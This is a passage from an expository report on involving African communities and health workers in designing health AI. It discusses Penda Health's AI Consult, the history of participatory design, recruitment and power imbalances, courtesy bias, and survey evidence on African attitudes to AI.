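# Designing Health AI with African Communities and Health Workers: What Participation Adds and Where It Falls Short

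## Background: participation, health AI and African health systems

Health AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to help clinicians diagnose and treat patients, or to advise patients directly. In several African countries, developers now involve nurses, clinical officers, community health workers and patients in designing these tools, expecting a tool to fit a clinic better when people from that clinic have helped design it. The practice has several names, which imply different commitments to participants.

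One such tool, AI Consult, runs in the Nairobi clinics of Penda Health, a Kenyan social enterprise. It passes a clinician's notes to a large language model (an AI model trained on huge amounts of text that writes text in reply to instructions) and displays a warning if the model finds a problem. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda (a clinician who has a diploma rather than a medical degree and sees patients on her own), describes examining a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

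A single visit proves very little about the tool, but it is a good case for clarifying terms because Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) write in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda developed AI Consult through "iterative co-design with frontline clinicians".

### Four names for involving people

User-centred design, or human-centred design, means designing around what users need and testing with them repeatedly. The international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019, confirmed as current in 2025), defines it as an approach that "aims to make interactive systems more usable". The standard calls for users' involvement throughout. But ISO wrote it for the people who manage design projects, and the definition gives users no vote, so they supply knowledge while the developer makes the decisions.

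Participatory design gives participants a share in the decisions. Its workshops and prototypes are much like those of other design approaches, but Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, argue that they serve a different purpose, which is to support democracy and the standing of participants as skilled people. Otukpa, Ziraba and Bain (2026), in *Co-creation in research, policy engagement and advocacy*, draw on two decades of projects at the African Population and Health Research Center in Nairobi to propose a more direct test. They ask whether people outside the research team could have changed the direction of the work against the researchers' wishes, and whether there is evidence that they did.

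Co-design means joint sessions where developers and users sketch, debate and try out ideas, but the term doesn't specify who makes the decisions afterwards. Community engagement is a term from health research that covers informing, consulting and working with a community throughout a project, whether or not the project involves design.

Korom and colleagues report that Penda's clinical quality team wrote the specification and acceptance criteria for AI Consult. That team and the IT staff tried hard to break the tool before it reached the clinics, and they kept changing it in response to clinicians' comments. This is careful user-centred design. To make it participatory, clinical officers would have needed a share in an actual decision, such as which warnings may stop them from moving to the next screen, and a real chance of winning the argument. Community engagement would have started with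 parents in the neighbourhoods around the clinics who bring their children in. The term "co-design" fits what Penda did well enough, but it is too broad to show whether clinicians shared in decisions. It also matters that a Nairobi health provider made the decisions, rather than OpenAI, the American company whose model the tool uses.

Confusion over these terms is common. *Digital Health Technologies for Maternal and Child Health in Africa* combined a review of 141 articles with interviews. In every discipline, at least one interviewee did not distinguish community-based co-design from community engagement. Interviewees often involved people only to test the usability of an existing tool, in some cases only after its launch.

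### The end user and the affected community

Njeri is the end user of AI Consult because she operates it. The boy and his parents never see the yellow box, but it changed what happened to him, so they belong to the affected community without being end users. The affected community is everyone whose care, data or work a tool changes, whether or not they use it, and it also includes the specialist who received the referral. ISO defines users more broadly, to include people who make use of a system's output and those who maintain it. The narrower definition is more useful for health tools because the people who operate a tool are the easiest to recruit, and their views are the most easily mistaken for those of everyone it affects.

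The review of maternal and child health tools found that mistake throughout its material. Most projects worked with community health workers, local people with short training who give basic care and advice outside clinics, and treated them as stand-ins for parents. These workers often have families' trust and know their circumstances, but an app that makes their rounds easier may do nothing that a mother wants. Only six of the articles dealt with grandparents and other caregivers, and only one took family structure into account in the design, although a grandmother's advice can decide whether a young mother uses a tool at all. Many projects also consulted the health workers late or simply asked them to use the finished app. The review adds that a change of attitude would not remove every barrier, because parents who live on what they earn each day cannot give up income to attend a series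 of workshops.

### Norwegian unions and HIV activists

Participatory design began as trade-union politics. According to Kuhn and Winograd's *Participatory Design* (1996), the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metalworkers Union in the early 1970s to give its members influence over the computer systems entering their workplaces. This led to a national agreement on unions' rights in designing and introducing new technology. Bjerknes and Bratteteig's *User Participation* (1994) dates the metalworkers' project to 1971–73 and describes its successors in Sweden and Denmark. It also repeats three reasons that researchers gave in 1977 for involving users: designers learn more about the work, users form realistic expectations and resist less, and workers gain a say in decisions that affect them.

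Later projects moved from bargaining to building systems. UTOPIA (1981–84) set out to design page make-up software with newspaper graphics workers. The workers found formal system descriptions too abstract, so the designers switched to mock-ups, using paper boxes for a mouse and a laser printer. This let the workers show their craft by doing it. The supplier then ran short of capital and the product never came into use. The newspapers also employed typists, mostly women, to key in what journalists had written on typewriters. Bjerknes and Bratteteig see the project as favouring the graphics workers, who took part in the design, at the expense of women and unskilled men. In Florence (1984–87), a project with hospital nurses, the team found it could not work with nurses alone, so it added doctors and nursing assistants. The hospital kept using the pilot system after the project ended.

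Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who had written about Florence while it was under way, conclude that user participation did little to make working life more democratic. The two practical reasons on the 1977 list carried over easily to other countries and trades, but the political one had depended on strong unions. Otukpa and colleagues cite a warning from Bødker and Kyng, two veterans of the field, that designers have kept the methods but quietly stopped redistributing authority. The warning applies quite strongly to health care, where a mother waiting at a clinic usually has no equivalent of a metalworkers' union to support her.

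Participation came to African health research through HIV. *Challenges of establishing a Community Advisory Board (CAB)* recounts how activists in the United States demanded a voice in AIDS studies in the late 1980s and eventually changed how the country approves drugs. Funders responded by requiring community advisory boards, panels of local people who advise a study. *Engaging with Community Advisory Boards (CABs) in Lusaka Zambia* dates the first such rule from the US National Institutes of Health to 1987, while *A place at the table* dates a rule from the agency's infectious disease institute to 1990; these may well be separate rules. Uganda formed one of Africa's first boards in the 1990s, alongside an HIV vaccine project. The model later spread to malaria research, including a trial site at Bagamoyo in Tanzania. *Patient-public engagement strategies for health system improvement in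 sub-Saharan Africa* covers reports of boards from ten countries and cautions that influential individuals can monopolise them.

*Capacity of community advisory boards for effective engagement in clinical research* (Mugenyi, Mijumbi and colleagues, 2021) shows what boards can do in Uganda. It draws on a survey of 73 members and interviews with 24 board chairs, investigators and liaison officers. Boards comment on consent forms, local norms and the incentives a trial offers, but have no say over the science. One liaison officer recalled struggling to explain a double-blind trial, in which neither volunteers nor researchers know who gets which treatment. The board advised the team to replace the single word it had been using with a description of the procedure and the reason for it, and people then understood.

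In the same survey, half the board members had never had any training in what a board does, and nearly three-quarters had no guidelines to work from. Researchers or their institutions appoint the boards and cover their costs. One investigator said that boards are independent in theory, "but practically they are not", and a liaison officer called the local one "a ghost committee". A health AI project that sets up an advisory board takes on these weaknesses too.

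### Being participated in Namibia

Union projects and advisory boards both treat participation as something that organisers set up. *Being Participated* (Winschiers-Theophilus, Chivuno-Kuria and colleagues, 2010) describes how a team led from the Polytechnic of Namibia had to give up that idea in Herero villages in the east of the country. From 2008, the team tried to build a digital store of local knowledge there. One researcher had grown up in one of the villages, and his family ties gave the team access. The team asked the village elder for consent and told him about each activity before anyone else; other villagers joined the discussion only on the second visit. The researchers came for two or three days at a time and spent much of that time waiting, because the villagers fitted the project around their own day. Discussion took place in a big circle, and the elders did most of the talking.

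Standard design methods did badly in such settings. The lead author had already found that brainstorming clashed with the habits of Namibian user groups. Brainstorming relies on everyone calling out ideas, so it works poorly where junior people do not voice opinions in front of their seniors. Winschiers-Theophilus, Bidwell and Blake (2012) argue that the usual participatory techniques can even hinder participation. The villagers had their own long-standing way of participating, through meetings that continue until people agree. When they outnumbered the designers in their own village, they led the sessions and kept departing from the plan. Winschiers-Theophilus, Bidwell and colleagues (2012), in *Community Consensus*, call this "being participated", meaning that the community draws the designers into its practice and the designers lose control of the schedule.

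In an earlier project more directly relevant to health AI, the same team tested a system that advised southern African farmers on their land and showed the logic behind each recommendation. The farmers wanted to know who among the people they knew had followed the advice, and did not care about the logic. AI Consult also gives a reason with its warnings. Clinical officers' professional training may make them more willing to weigh such reasons, but designers should check this with them.

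I would be wary of stretching the Namibian findings too far.

The team worked at only two sites among one people, yet it suggests that participation already works this way in "most" of rural sub-Saharan Africa. The idea for the knowledge store came from researchers in the capital, and some villagers hoped mainly that the recordings would alert the government to their need for water and electricity. Working through an elder also has drawbacks. When the team interviewed women individually, in front of a camera and several researchers, the women tended to cut the session short, but they suggested uses that would help keep up family ties, and these gave the team new design ideas.

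### Clinics, languages and money

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians for every 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* to explain why clinical officers provide so much primary care in Kenya and many other countries. Kenyan clinical officers study for three years, spend a fourth year as supervised interns, and then treat patients of every age, often with no senior colleague to ask. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already entered the health system.

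Regional averages hide large differences between African settings. Penda has kept electronic records since 2017, and its clinics stay open around the clock in a capital city. When the design team arrived in the Herero villages more than fifteen years ago, the villages lacked electricity and internet connections, and some residents had never used a mobile phone, though phones have spread since. AI Consult queries a remote model several times in each visit, so it needs a working connection all day. Text messages can work on a weaker network, but they do little for people who read with difficulty. Language varies just as much within a single country. For their 24 interviews in Uganda, Mugenyi and colleagues had to translate from Luganda, Runyankole, Lusoga and Lusamia. Accordingly, Eke, Nkwo and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 63 works on responsible AI in Africa in *Whose responsibility?*,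 argue against replacing a Western standard with a single African one.

Donors pay for much of the work described so far. The Gates Foundation funded the trial of AI Consult and also supports the global health team at NPR, the American broadcaster that reported Njeri's story. The African Population and Health Research Center grew out of a fellowship programme with Rockefeller Foundation money. A few years after it became independent in 2001, one funder's withdrawal put its survival in doubt.

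### Why AI is harder to co-design than a form

Three kinds of tools recur in African health AI. Decision support tools, such as AI Consult, advise clinicians during care. Patient chatbots, such as the HIV chatbot for young women in southern Africa, answer patients' questions directly. Image-reading software checks X-rays, scans or photographs for signs of disease. A health worker operates this software, and the patient may never learn that it was used.

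A nurse can change a paper form by crossing out a line, but cannot edit a language model this way, and its makers have usually finished training it before any clinic gets involved. Elmqvist and colleagues put the cost of the largest models at over a billion dollars and conclude that communities cannot realistically take part in training them. They see the most room for participation when developers adapt a general model to a particular use. In AI Consult, this adaptation consists largely of written instructions, including a summary of clinical guidelines, details about Penda and examples of good warnings. Clinicians can influence all of these instructions, but not the model's training data. Agweyu and colleagues note that this data comes largely from rich countries' health systems and may match African diseases, record-keeping and resources poorly. Smaller models leave more room for participation,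 and Elmqvist and colleagues point to a translation project for over 30 African languages in which people without formal training contributed to the research.

A workshop is also a poor place to find out how a model will behave. UTOPIA's designers could use a paper box to represent a printer, but a language model's answer depends on the particular notes it receives, and a morning's session covers only a few cases. Penda's staff found in testing that the model raised its most urgent warning far too often over missing details in a patient's history. Clinicians would probably have said yes if asked beforehand whether they wanted warnings about incomplete histories.

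AI tools can also change after people have helped to design them. *Does AI make PD obsolete?* (2018) attributes every new difficulty that AI poses for participatory design to AI systems changing unpredictably over time. That seems too strong, since a model that never changed would still come from elsewhere and still surprise people. But change is a real problem, and with language models it often happens when one model replaces another. Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o for AI Consult, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models. Korom and colleagues designed the tool so that any model could replace GPT-4o. That is sensible, but a new model may behave differently from the one whose warnings Penda's clinicians helped to tune.

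## Deciding who takes part and how much say they have

Before the first workshop, a developer has to decide how much participants may change and whom to invite. Both choices limit what the workshops can achieve. If a team has already fixed the purpose, budget and launch date, mothers who attend will have no say in those decisions, however well the sessions are run. Even when a team offers participants real authority, that authority may go to the relatives of a local chief, depending on whom the team invites.

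### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale for how much say people have comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of involvement by how much power citizens have over the result. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials set out to "educate" or "cure" people and give them no part in planning. Arnstein called the next three rungs tokenism. Informing means telling people what will happen, often without letting them respond. Consultation means asking for their opinions, for instance in surveys or neighbourhood meetings. Placation means putting a few hand-picked people on a committee, where they can advise but officials still decide. Citizens start to have power at partnership, where they negotiate with officials and share decisions. Under delegated power they have the deciding voice on a particular plan, and under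 citizen control they run the programme.

Arnstein wrote that consultation on its own is "still a sham" because it gives people no assurance that officials will take their views into account. By that standard, even a careful usability test is tokenism. Arnstein was ranking forms of participation by how much influence they guarantee, and no one has reported that clinicians at Penda Health had any such guarantee. The word still sounds harsh in their case, because the developers kept changing AI Consult in response to their comments. Consultation can improve a tool a great deal as long as the developer wants to listen.

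The ladder fits health AI imperfectly. It divides people into powerful officials and powerless citizens, but a nurse has a lot of power over a patient and almost none over a software supplier. One project can also be on several rungs at once, for example if nurses share in one decision and the company makes another without telling anyone outside it.

### What participants usually get to decide

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on nine traditions of participation to set out a scale of four modes for AI projects. A developer can consult people, for example by having them rank some options, include them in discussing options it has already drawn up, or collaborate with them in creating the options. In the fourth mode, participants own the process, which means they also settle how to make the decisions. The framework applies four questions to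 each mode: why the project involves people, what is open to their input, who takes part and in what form.

Delgado and colleagues then applied the framework to 80 research papers on participatory design of AI systems and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. All 80 projects let participants influence the interface. Only eight let them influence the model itself, such as the features it used or its threshold for classifying a case. Eight involved participants in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out AI. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that collected participants' preferences or values, 57 engaged them only once. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," one interviewee said, adding that this was better than nothing.

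The search partly explains why participants could rule out AI in none of the projects. If a community had turned AI down, the researchers would have had no AI system to write a paper about. Delgado and colleagues also searched mainly computing conferences, so they would have missed most of what charities and health ministries do. Still, the search alone is unlikely to explain why participants could shape the purpose of only eight projects out of 80.

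A newer count, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), is much more favourable. It catalogued 131 participatory AI projects, 16 of them in Africa, including seven in Kenya. Participants helped formulate the problem in 85 projects and had a role in governance in 72. Yet *Co-Producing AI* (2025), which proposes a more participatory way of developing AI, describes problem definition as mostly left to experts. Much of the difference comes from the catalogue's entry rule, which admitted only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions and excluded those that did nothing beyond user testing. This removed many of the weakest cases. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German. The counts agree fairly well on participation in work on the model itself. Mushkani found participation in model training in 16 projects and in model development in nine.

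*Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) found 37 studies that involved clinical staff in designing decision support tools like AI Consult. Only eight used the terms co-design or participatory design. Staff mostly helped define requirements, fit the tool to clinical routines and make its explanations understandable, though in six studies they also helped choose the variables for training the model.

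None of this shows whether participants have gained influence since 2023, because each team selected its projects by different rules. Participants can have more say, including in Africa. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) graded 37 projects on Delgado's scale and placed ten in the "own" mode for at least some participants. One of the ten is a translation project for African languages, and another modelled farming and grazing land in rural Zimbabwe with the people who live there. Kim and colleagues picked their projects for variety, so ten in 37 is not a typical rate.

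### Recording who could change each decision

A team should keep a record of participation for each decision, because a single label for the whole project hides most of what matters. Mushkani proposes recording at least the stage of the work, the groups that took part, the decisions they influenced, and the mechanism that turned their input into a decision. The record should also include what happened when participants and the developer disagreed.

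Suppose a company in a capital city wins a foreign grant to build a chatbot for pregnant women in one rural district. Women send questions by phone, a language model answers, and the software passes alarming messages to a nurse. The company works with three nurses and a panel of twelve mothers.

| Decision | Who made it | What participants could do | What happened | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build at all | Donor and company | Nothing: the company signed the grant three months before the first meeting | Nobody raised the question | None |
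| Which problem to work on | Company | Mothers could comment | Mothers asked for transport to the clinic; the company kept to answering questions | Consult |
| Which data to use | Company and nurses | Nurses could strike out any sample answer; mothers never saw the answers | Nurses struck out 40 of 300 | Nurses: collaborate. Mothers: none |
| Interface | Company | Mothers tried two versions | Mothers asked for voice messages and the company added them | Consult |
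| Alert threshold (how alarming a message must be to reach a nurse) | Company and nurses together | Nurses could block a setting | Nurses insisted on seeing every report of a severe headache; the company gave way | Nurses: collaborate. Mothers: none |
| Launch | Company | The panel had a written right to delay it | The panel voted for a month's delay; the company launched on time | Collaborate on paper, consult in practice |
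| Shutdown | Company | Nothing | The grant ends in two years and nobody has a plan | None |

This company could truthfully say that it co-designed its chatbot with mothers and nurses, even though the nurses could veto two decisions and the mothers changed only the voice messages. But a low mode of participation can still have a large effect. For a woman who reads with difficulty, that change may well matter more than anything else in the table.

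The launch row is the most revealing because the two sides wanted different things. The African Population and Health Research Center's test is whether outsiders could have changed the work's direction against the researchers' wishes, and applying it requires at least one such disagreement. If the developer was happy to grant every request in the log, readers cannot tell from it who had the power. Teams should also date each entry when they make the decision. A table filled in from memory after launch can easily become participation-washing, in which participation lends approval to choices that nobody outside the company could change.

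It is fairly easy to tell from a project's files when participants had little or no say. The grant agreement or supplier contract may have named the product before the first community meeting. Minutes may list comments under "feedback" with no decision after them, or the team may close requests without giving a reason. Sometimes the only changes traceable to participants are to colours, wording and menus.

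Whether mothers should have had a say in the alert threshold is a harder question. Nurses are better placed to judge the medical side, because they know what a severe headache late in pregnancy can mean and mothers generally do not. A more sensitive setting catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms, and a false alarm may send a healthy woman on a long and expensive journey. How many such journeys are worth one emergency caught in time is not a purely medical question, and mothers could discuss it if the team showed them the likely numbers. An interviewee of Delgado and colleagues similarly said that people without AI expertise cannot begin the conversation until someone explains what the design choices would do.

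Delgado and colleagues do not claim that every project should aim for ownership, and one of their interviewees pointed out that participants have other commitments. Twelve mothers cannot sit in on every decision about a piece of software, but they could choose at the start the two or three decisions they care about most. None of the 80 projects involved people that early in discussing their own role.

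### Entry through chiefs

A woman can't use a veto if she never hears about the project. In many rural areas, a team has to start with local leaders. As one participant in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Baka, Krischer and colleagues, 2026) said, "you have to speak to the chiefs and opinion leaders first". Leaders who approve of the plan then introduce the team to everyone else.

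Baka and colleagues interviewed 21 people who develop or study health AI: 11 researchers and 10 innovators, many of whom ran or worked for start-ups. Seven were in Africa (two each in Kenya and Ghana and one each in Uganda, Tanzania and Egypt). The others were in Lebanon, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia, the Philippines, Mexico, Colombia and Argentina. The interviewees argued that participation must go beyond consultation to shared decisions, and that international projects often arrive with their goals and datasets already fixed. Baka and colleagues conclude that human involvement is indispensable for accuracy and fairness. The interviews cannot establish that, since nobody compared tools made with and without it, but they are good evidence of the problems developers face.

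The study is also an example of selective participation. Baka and colleagues recruited grantees of one funder, Canada's International Development Research Centre, and interviewed them over Zoom, mostly in English and without pay, so a nurse with no grant and a poor internet connection could not have taken part. The researchers acknowledge several of these limits, including that none of them works at the institutions they studied.

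Going through a chief helps because he can vouch for strangers, and a team that goes around him may not get a second visit. But he will tend to introduce people he knows and thinks well of. For the maternal-health chatbot, that could leave out an unmarried schoolgirl who is hiding a pregnancy, a family that has recently moved in, or a woman whose husband is in a land dispute with the chief's brother. His approval may also make it awkward for anyone else to refuse. The subject matter makes these problems worse. Participants told Baka and colleagues that people in some communities do not talk openly about maternal health, and that women are more comfortable discussing such problems with other women. In the Namibian villages, too, women shared their new ideas in separate interviews.

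A team can ask a chief for permission to work without asking him for names, and then find participants another way, such as through the clinic's antenatal register. That register misses women who never come to the clinic, so the team also needs another way to reach them. The simplest safeguard is to add a column to the recruitment list showing who introduced each person. If the same name appears throughout the column, or several participants share the chief's surname, the team has recruited from a single social network. A list with no refusals should also raise doubts about how free people felt to say no.

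### Entry through organisations and stand-ins

Developers who do not recruit through a chief usually recruit through an organisation. Of the 37 projects that Kim and colleagues studied, 22 recruited through organisations such as charities, universities and advocacy groups, and 10 through personal networks; some did both. Researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects, and participants started it in only five.

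The five AI researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said that working through community organisations helps because these groups already have people's trust and can take on some of the logistics, while cold calls often fail. One described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profits without getting a single collaboration. Another made cold calls anyway, because a researcher who stays "too close to home" keeps hearing from the same circle. Kim and colleagues chose interviewees they knew of, most of whom worked at universities. They did not interview the community groups, who might give a different account.

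African health projects often recruit participants through an NGO with a mothers' group or a patients' club. Members have time for meetings and have usually heard the NGO's health messages many times, so they may find a chatbot's advice clearer and more agreeable than their neighbours would. They may also depend on the NGO for other help. Such recruitment shows in the records when the attendance sheet matches the NGO's membership list or participants repeat phrases from its leaflets.

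When reaching people directly would take too long, teams ask someone else to speak for them. Delgado and colleagues found teachers playing the part of children, actors playing patients, and a company treating its employees as representatives of the groups they came from. Some teams trained a model on people's stated preferences and let it vote on their behalf, although one interviewee had seen people's priorities change while they were answering the questions. Rambach and colleagues found that the people who took part in designing clinical tools were mostly the intended users, especially doctors, and seldom people the tools affected indirectly. Kim and colleagues cite a hospital project that left out patients because the tool was for staff.

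Rules meant to protect people sometimes keep them from taking part. One of Kim's interviewees left out a whole group because getting past the ethics board and other hurdles could have added years to the study. The interviewee later regretted this, feeling that even a small and biased sample would have been better than none. Pregnant teenagers are an obvious example of a group that could be excluded this way. If a project's documents describe what "mothers want" but its attendance sheets list only health workers, the health workers have stood in for the mothers.

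Few projects keep records good enough for such checks. Only 17 of the 37 in Kim's collection documented how they recruited every group that took part. Kim and colleagues recommend also recording which personal connections led to a partnership, who refused, and who never replied. Published papers usually leave out failures, which one interviewee considered "almost more useful" than successes.

### Language, reading and phones

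One of Baka's participants estimated that 60 to 70% of people in their country lacked regular internet access, and said that AI developers tend to build for people who are already connected, without meaning to. Recruitment can have the same bias. Suppose that of 100 pregnant women in the invented district, 60 have their own phone, 40 of those can read the language of the invitation, and 20 of those can spare a morning. A text message inviting women to a workshop could then recruit from only 20 of the 100 women the chatbot is for. The other 80 probably include many of those who live furthest from a clinic and have the most to gain from advice at home. Testing with only those 20 women will make the chatbot look easier to use than it is.

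A sign-up form that asks whether someone owns a phone can miss that the phone is shared. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) notes that data companies sometimes flag contributors as fraudulent for sharing an account, though sharing is common in households with one computer. If a woman shares her phone with her husband, he may read what she asks a maternal-health chatbot. A team that recruits only women with their own phones will not hear about this problem until after launch.

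Paper records can reveal these filters. If many women in the district cannot write and no consent form carries a thumbprint, the team did not reach them. Consent forms in only one language, in a district with four, suggest that the team also missed people who don't speak it. A team should record each participant's language, schooling and phone ownership when they join, then compare these with census or clinic figures.

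### Paying for lost time

A morning workshop can cost a market trader most of a day's income, plus the fare and childcare. A nurse who attends loses no salary, but patients wait longer unless the clinic finds cover. Rambach and colleagues found that only five of 37 studies reported paying participants or giving them protected working time, though others may have paid without reporting it.

One of Kim's interviewees argued that a budget has to cover the partner organisation and its staff as well as the participants, because someone has to coordinate the work. The go-betweens do much of this coordination. Hall and colleagues describe a project that collected data on the world's dishes through "community ambassadors", who won people's trust, made it practical for them to contribute and explained what local customs meant. The project depended on this work, and volunteers did most of it. Relying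 on volunteers may be fair when enthusiasts are documenting their own food, but it is a poor model for community health workers, many of whom are already underpaid, when they are working on a tool that a company may later sell.

If participants are paid, some may come only for the money or feel that they owe the payer a good review. If they are not paid, the group is limited to those who can afford to come. A flat sum that covers lost earnings and travel, given at the start and kept even if the participant leaves early, reduces the pressure to please. When a project gets payment wrong, the problem is usually visible in the attendance sheets. Traders and farm workers come once, and by the third session only people with salaries are left. The problem may be visible even sooner in the budget, if it covers the facilitator's hotel but includes no money for participants.

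### Polite answers to visitors with money

Courtesy bias is the tendency to tell interviewers what they seem to want to hear. People have good reason to be polite to visitors who bring a grant and perhaps the hope of a job or a better clinic. The Namibian villagers who hoped the project would help them get water and electricity had little reason to call the visitors' idea useless.

Differences in rank among participants have a similar effect. Rambach and colleagues describe one study that held separate walkthroughs for doctors and nurses so that the nurses would not simply defer to the doctors. This was an exception, and most of the 37 studies reported little about how they handled differences in power. None of these surveys measured courtesy bias, so its size in African health AI is unknown, and each team has to look for it in its own project.

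One way to check for courtesy bias is to include a version of the chatbot that the team knows to be bad, with slow replies or muddled advice. If mothers praise that version too, their praise for the real one is not evidence that it is good. It also helps to have someone from outside the project ask the questions, and to ask what a neighbour would find annoying, so that people can criticise without seeming rude. In the records, courtesy bias looks like success, with high scores from nearly everyone and no complaints in the minutes, so the team should compare the scores with the usage log. If all twelve mothers gave the chatbot full marks but only four have opened it since, the log is the better guide to what they think of it.

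## Finding out what people want and fear from health AI

Before a tool exists, developers can't check what people say against usage logs. They have to rely on formative research, meaning the surveys, interviews and focus groups they carry out before building. A mother can tell them how long she waited the last time her baby had a fever, what the journey cost and who else reads her phone. Her answers are much less reliable on whether she would use a chatbot she has never seen, or whether its advice would be any good.

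A survey can show how common an opinion is if the sample resembles the population, but respondents mostly have to choose from answers the researchers thought of. Interviews can reveal problems the researchers hadn't imagined, though a few dozen interviews can't show how widespread those problems are.

### Hopeful respondents and worried experts

In *Nteasee* (Twi for "to understand"), Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues (2025) used both methods. In one week of November 2023, a survey company gave a half-hour online questionnaire to 672 adults: 169 in Nigeria, 128 in South Africa and 125 each in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda. Respondents had to have finished secondary school, know something about AI and be able to read complex, technical English. More than half were under 30.

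The researchers advertised the interviews through their own networks, AI group chats and social media. From 445 volunteers they chose 50 experts in 17 countries, favouring long experience and a mix of fields. Twelve were doctors, twelve worked in AI, seven worked in public health and the rest worked elsewhere in digital health. A moderator interviewed each expert by video for at least 90 minutes. Both groups answered questions about trust, fairness, colonialism and a health chatbot.

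The public was hopeful. About three-quarters said they were likely to trust a diagnosis or other health intervention that relied partly on AI, and 98% saw at least some benefit for their country. Concern was moderate, and 47% rated theirs at one of the top three of five levels. Yet 66% expected AI to strengthen rich countries at Africa's expense, and only 33% said they would still use a tool that was less accurate for some groups.

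The experts also saw uses for AI, such as taking over paperwork, but they talked a lot about mistrust. They traced it to colonial history, secrecy about data and having no one to hold responsible when a machine gets a diagnosis wrong. One Kenyan doctor worried that former colonisers might bring in AI models to mine people's data.

A small experiment within the survey tested whether foreign ownership affects people's concerns. About half the respondents read about HealthMax International, a fictional American company that wanted health data from their country to improve its chatbot. The others read about HealthMax Afrique, based in their own country. Both companies kept some rights to make money from the data and might pass it to health insurers. Privacy concerns were high for 56% of those who read about the American company and 46% of those who read about the local one. Ratings for exploitation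 and data colonialism did not differ significantly. Because respondents were assigned a version at random, the experiment provides better evidence about foreign ownership than the survey's direct questions.

### Why the two groups sounded so different

Asiedu and colleagues excluded people who had never heard of AI, which probably explains part of the optimism. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that Kenya was one of only two countries out of 25 where fewer than half of adults had heard even a little about AI. Its samples in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa were nationally representative and interviewed face to face. The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025) takes its title from the result of a survey of over 3,000 people. The Pew poll also found that educated adults were more likely to be excited about AI, as Futurism's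 *Désabusé et Méfiant* reports, but people who were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life were not the largest group in any country. The experts were highly educated too, so education can't explain why they were more worried than the public.

Inexperience with AI explains less than it seems to, since 54% of the respondents were very familiar with it or used it regularly. But few of them would have seen an imported medical system perform poorly in a hospital, as many of the experts probably had. A doctor in Mauritius told the researchers that all the software and devices at work came from the United States or Europe, and that their output was "indicative only".

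Google paid for the study, and all its authors work or have worked there. The result is convenient for a company that sells AI internationally, and Asiedu and colleagues say it challenges the assumption that ordinary people share experts' objections to foreign AI tools. Respondents are unlikely to have given positive answers out of politeness to Google, because the survey was blinded, which usually means that respondents don't know who is paying. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* also reports very positive views in Nigeria and Ghana, from a 2025 poll of 61,316 people in 32 countries by a Saudi-based foundation. If Google's involvement affected the result, it more likely did so through the choice of respondents and questions. The researchers published the whole questionnaire, so readers can check the questions themselves.

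The questions seem to account for much of the contrast. To say they were "extremely concerned", respondents had to agree that "there are definite harms, and no benefits". Almost everyone saw some benefit, so someone who expected both great benefits and serious dangers could not accurately choose that answer. The experts had up to two hours to talk, and their questions included four about colonialism, which followed a reminder that its effects may still hold African countries back.

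The experts were also often describing other people's mistrust, while the survey respondents were speaking for themselves. One Nigerian AI researcher, for example, predicted that "some patients will still not trust the machine". The two groups answered different questions about bias as well. Most experts said AI would work worse for some groups of Africans, while most survey respondents said it would not work worse for them personally. Both could easily be right, because the survey respondents were better educated than most of their compatriots.

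### Maternal, sexual and reproductive health

Narrower questions get more practical answers. *Exploring Perceptions of Leveraging AI to Improve Outcomes* (King, Oseku and colleagues, 2026) presents the views of 59 people from seven African countries on AI for maternal, sexual and reproductive health. Sixteen joined a round table at an AI workshop in Senegal in 2022. Ten experts gave individual interviews, and seven members of a Ugandan community advisory board took part in a focus group. The other 26, who included health educators, entrepreneurs, policymakers and religious leaders, attended workshops in 2025.

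All sessions were in English. The participant list includes two young people but has no category for patients or pregnant women. Partway through, the researchers noticed that their participants were similar to them in age, education and exposure to AI, and they brought younger people into the later sessions.

Participants valued AI most for filling gaps where skilled staff are not always available and directing care to the patients who need it most. A Tanzanian NGO manager wanted to predict which women and children needed special care, so the organisation could stop sending everyone the same general messages. Others mentioned using AI to track medical supplies and chatbots to answer health questions. A community leader on the advisory board thought AI could help fishermen, who move around too much to keep going to one clinic.

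Better software would address only some of the reasons their confidence was limited. Internet access is expensive and electricity is unreliable. Health workers worry about their jobs, and many know little about AI. Developers struggle to get health data, and what they get was often collected for another purpose and has gaps. One workshop participant asked if there was somewhere to "deposit my Ateso" (a Ugandan language) so that AI tools could use it. A retired teacher on the board said some patients expect to be treated badly if they go to the health centre and don't find "Stella", the person they know.

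The study was part of a project to build an AI hub for this area of health, and its focus group began with a 45-minute presentation on AI, its uses and the hub's work. Some introduction was probably necessary, but one this long, from an organisation that promotes AI, makes it hard to separate what participants already thought from what they had just heard.

### What health workers say

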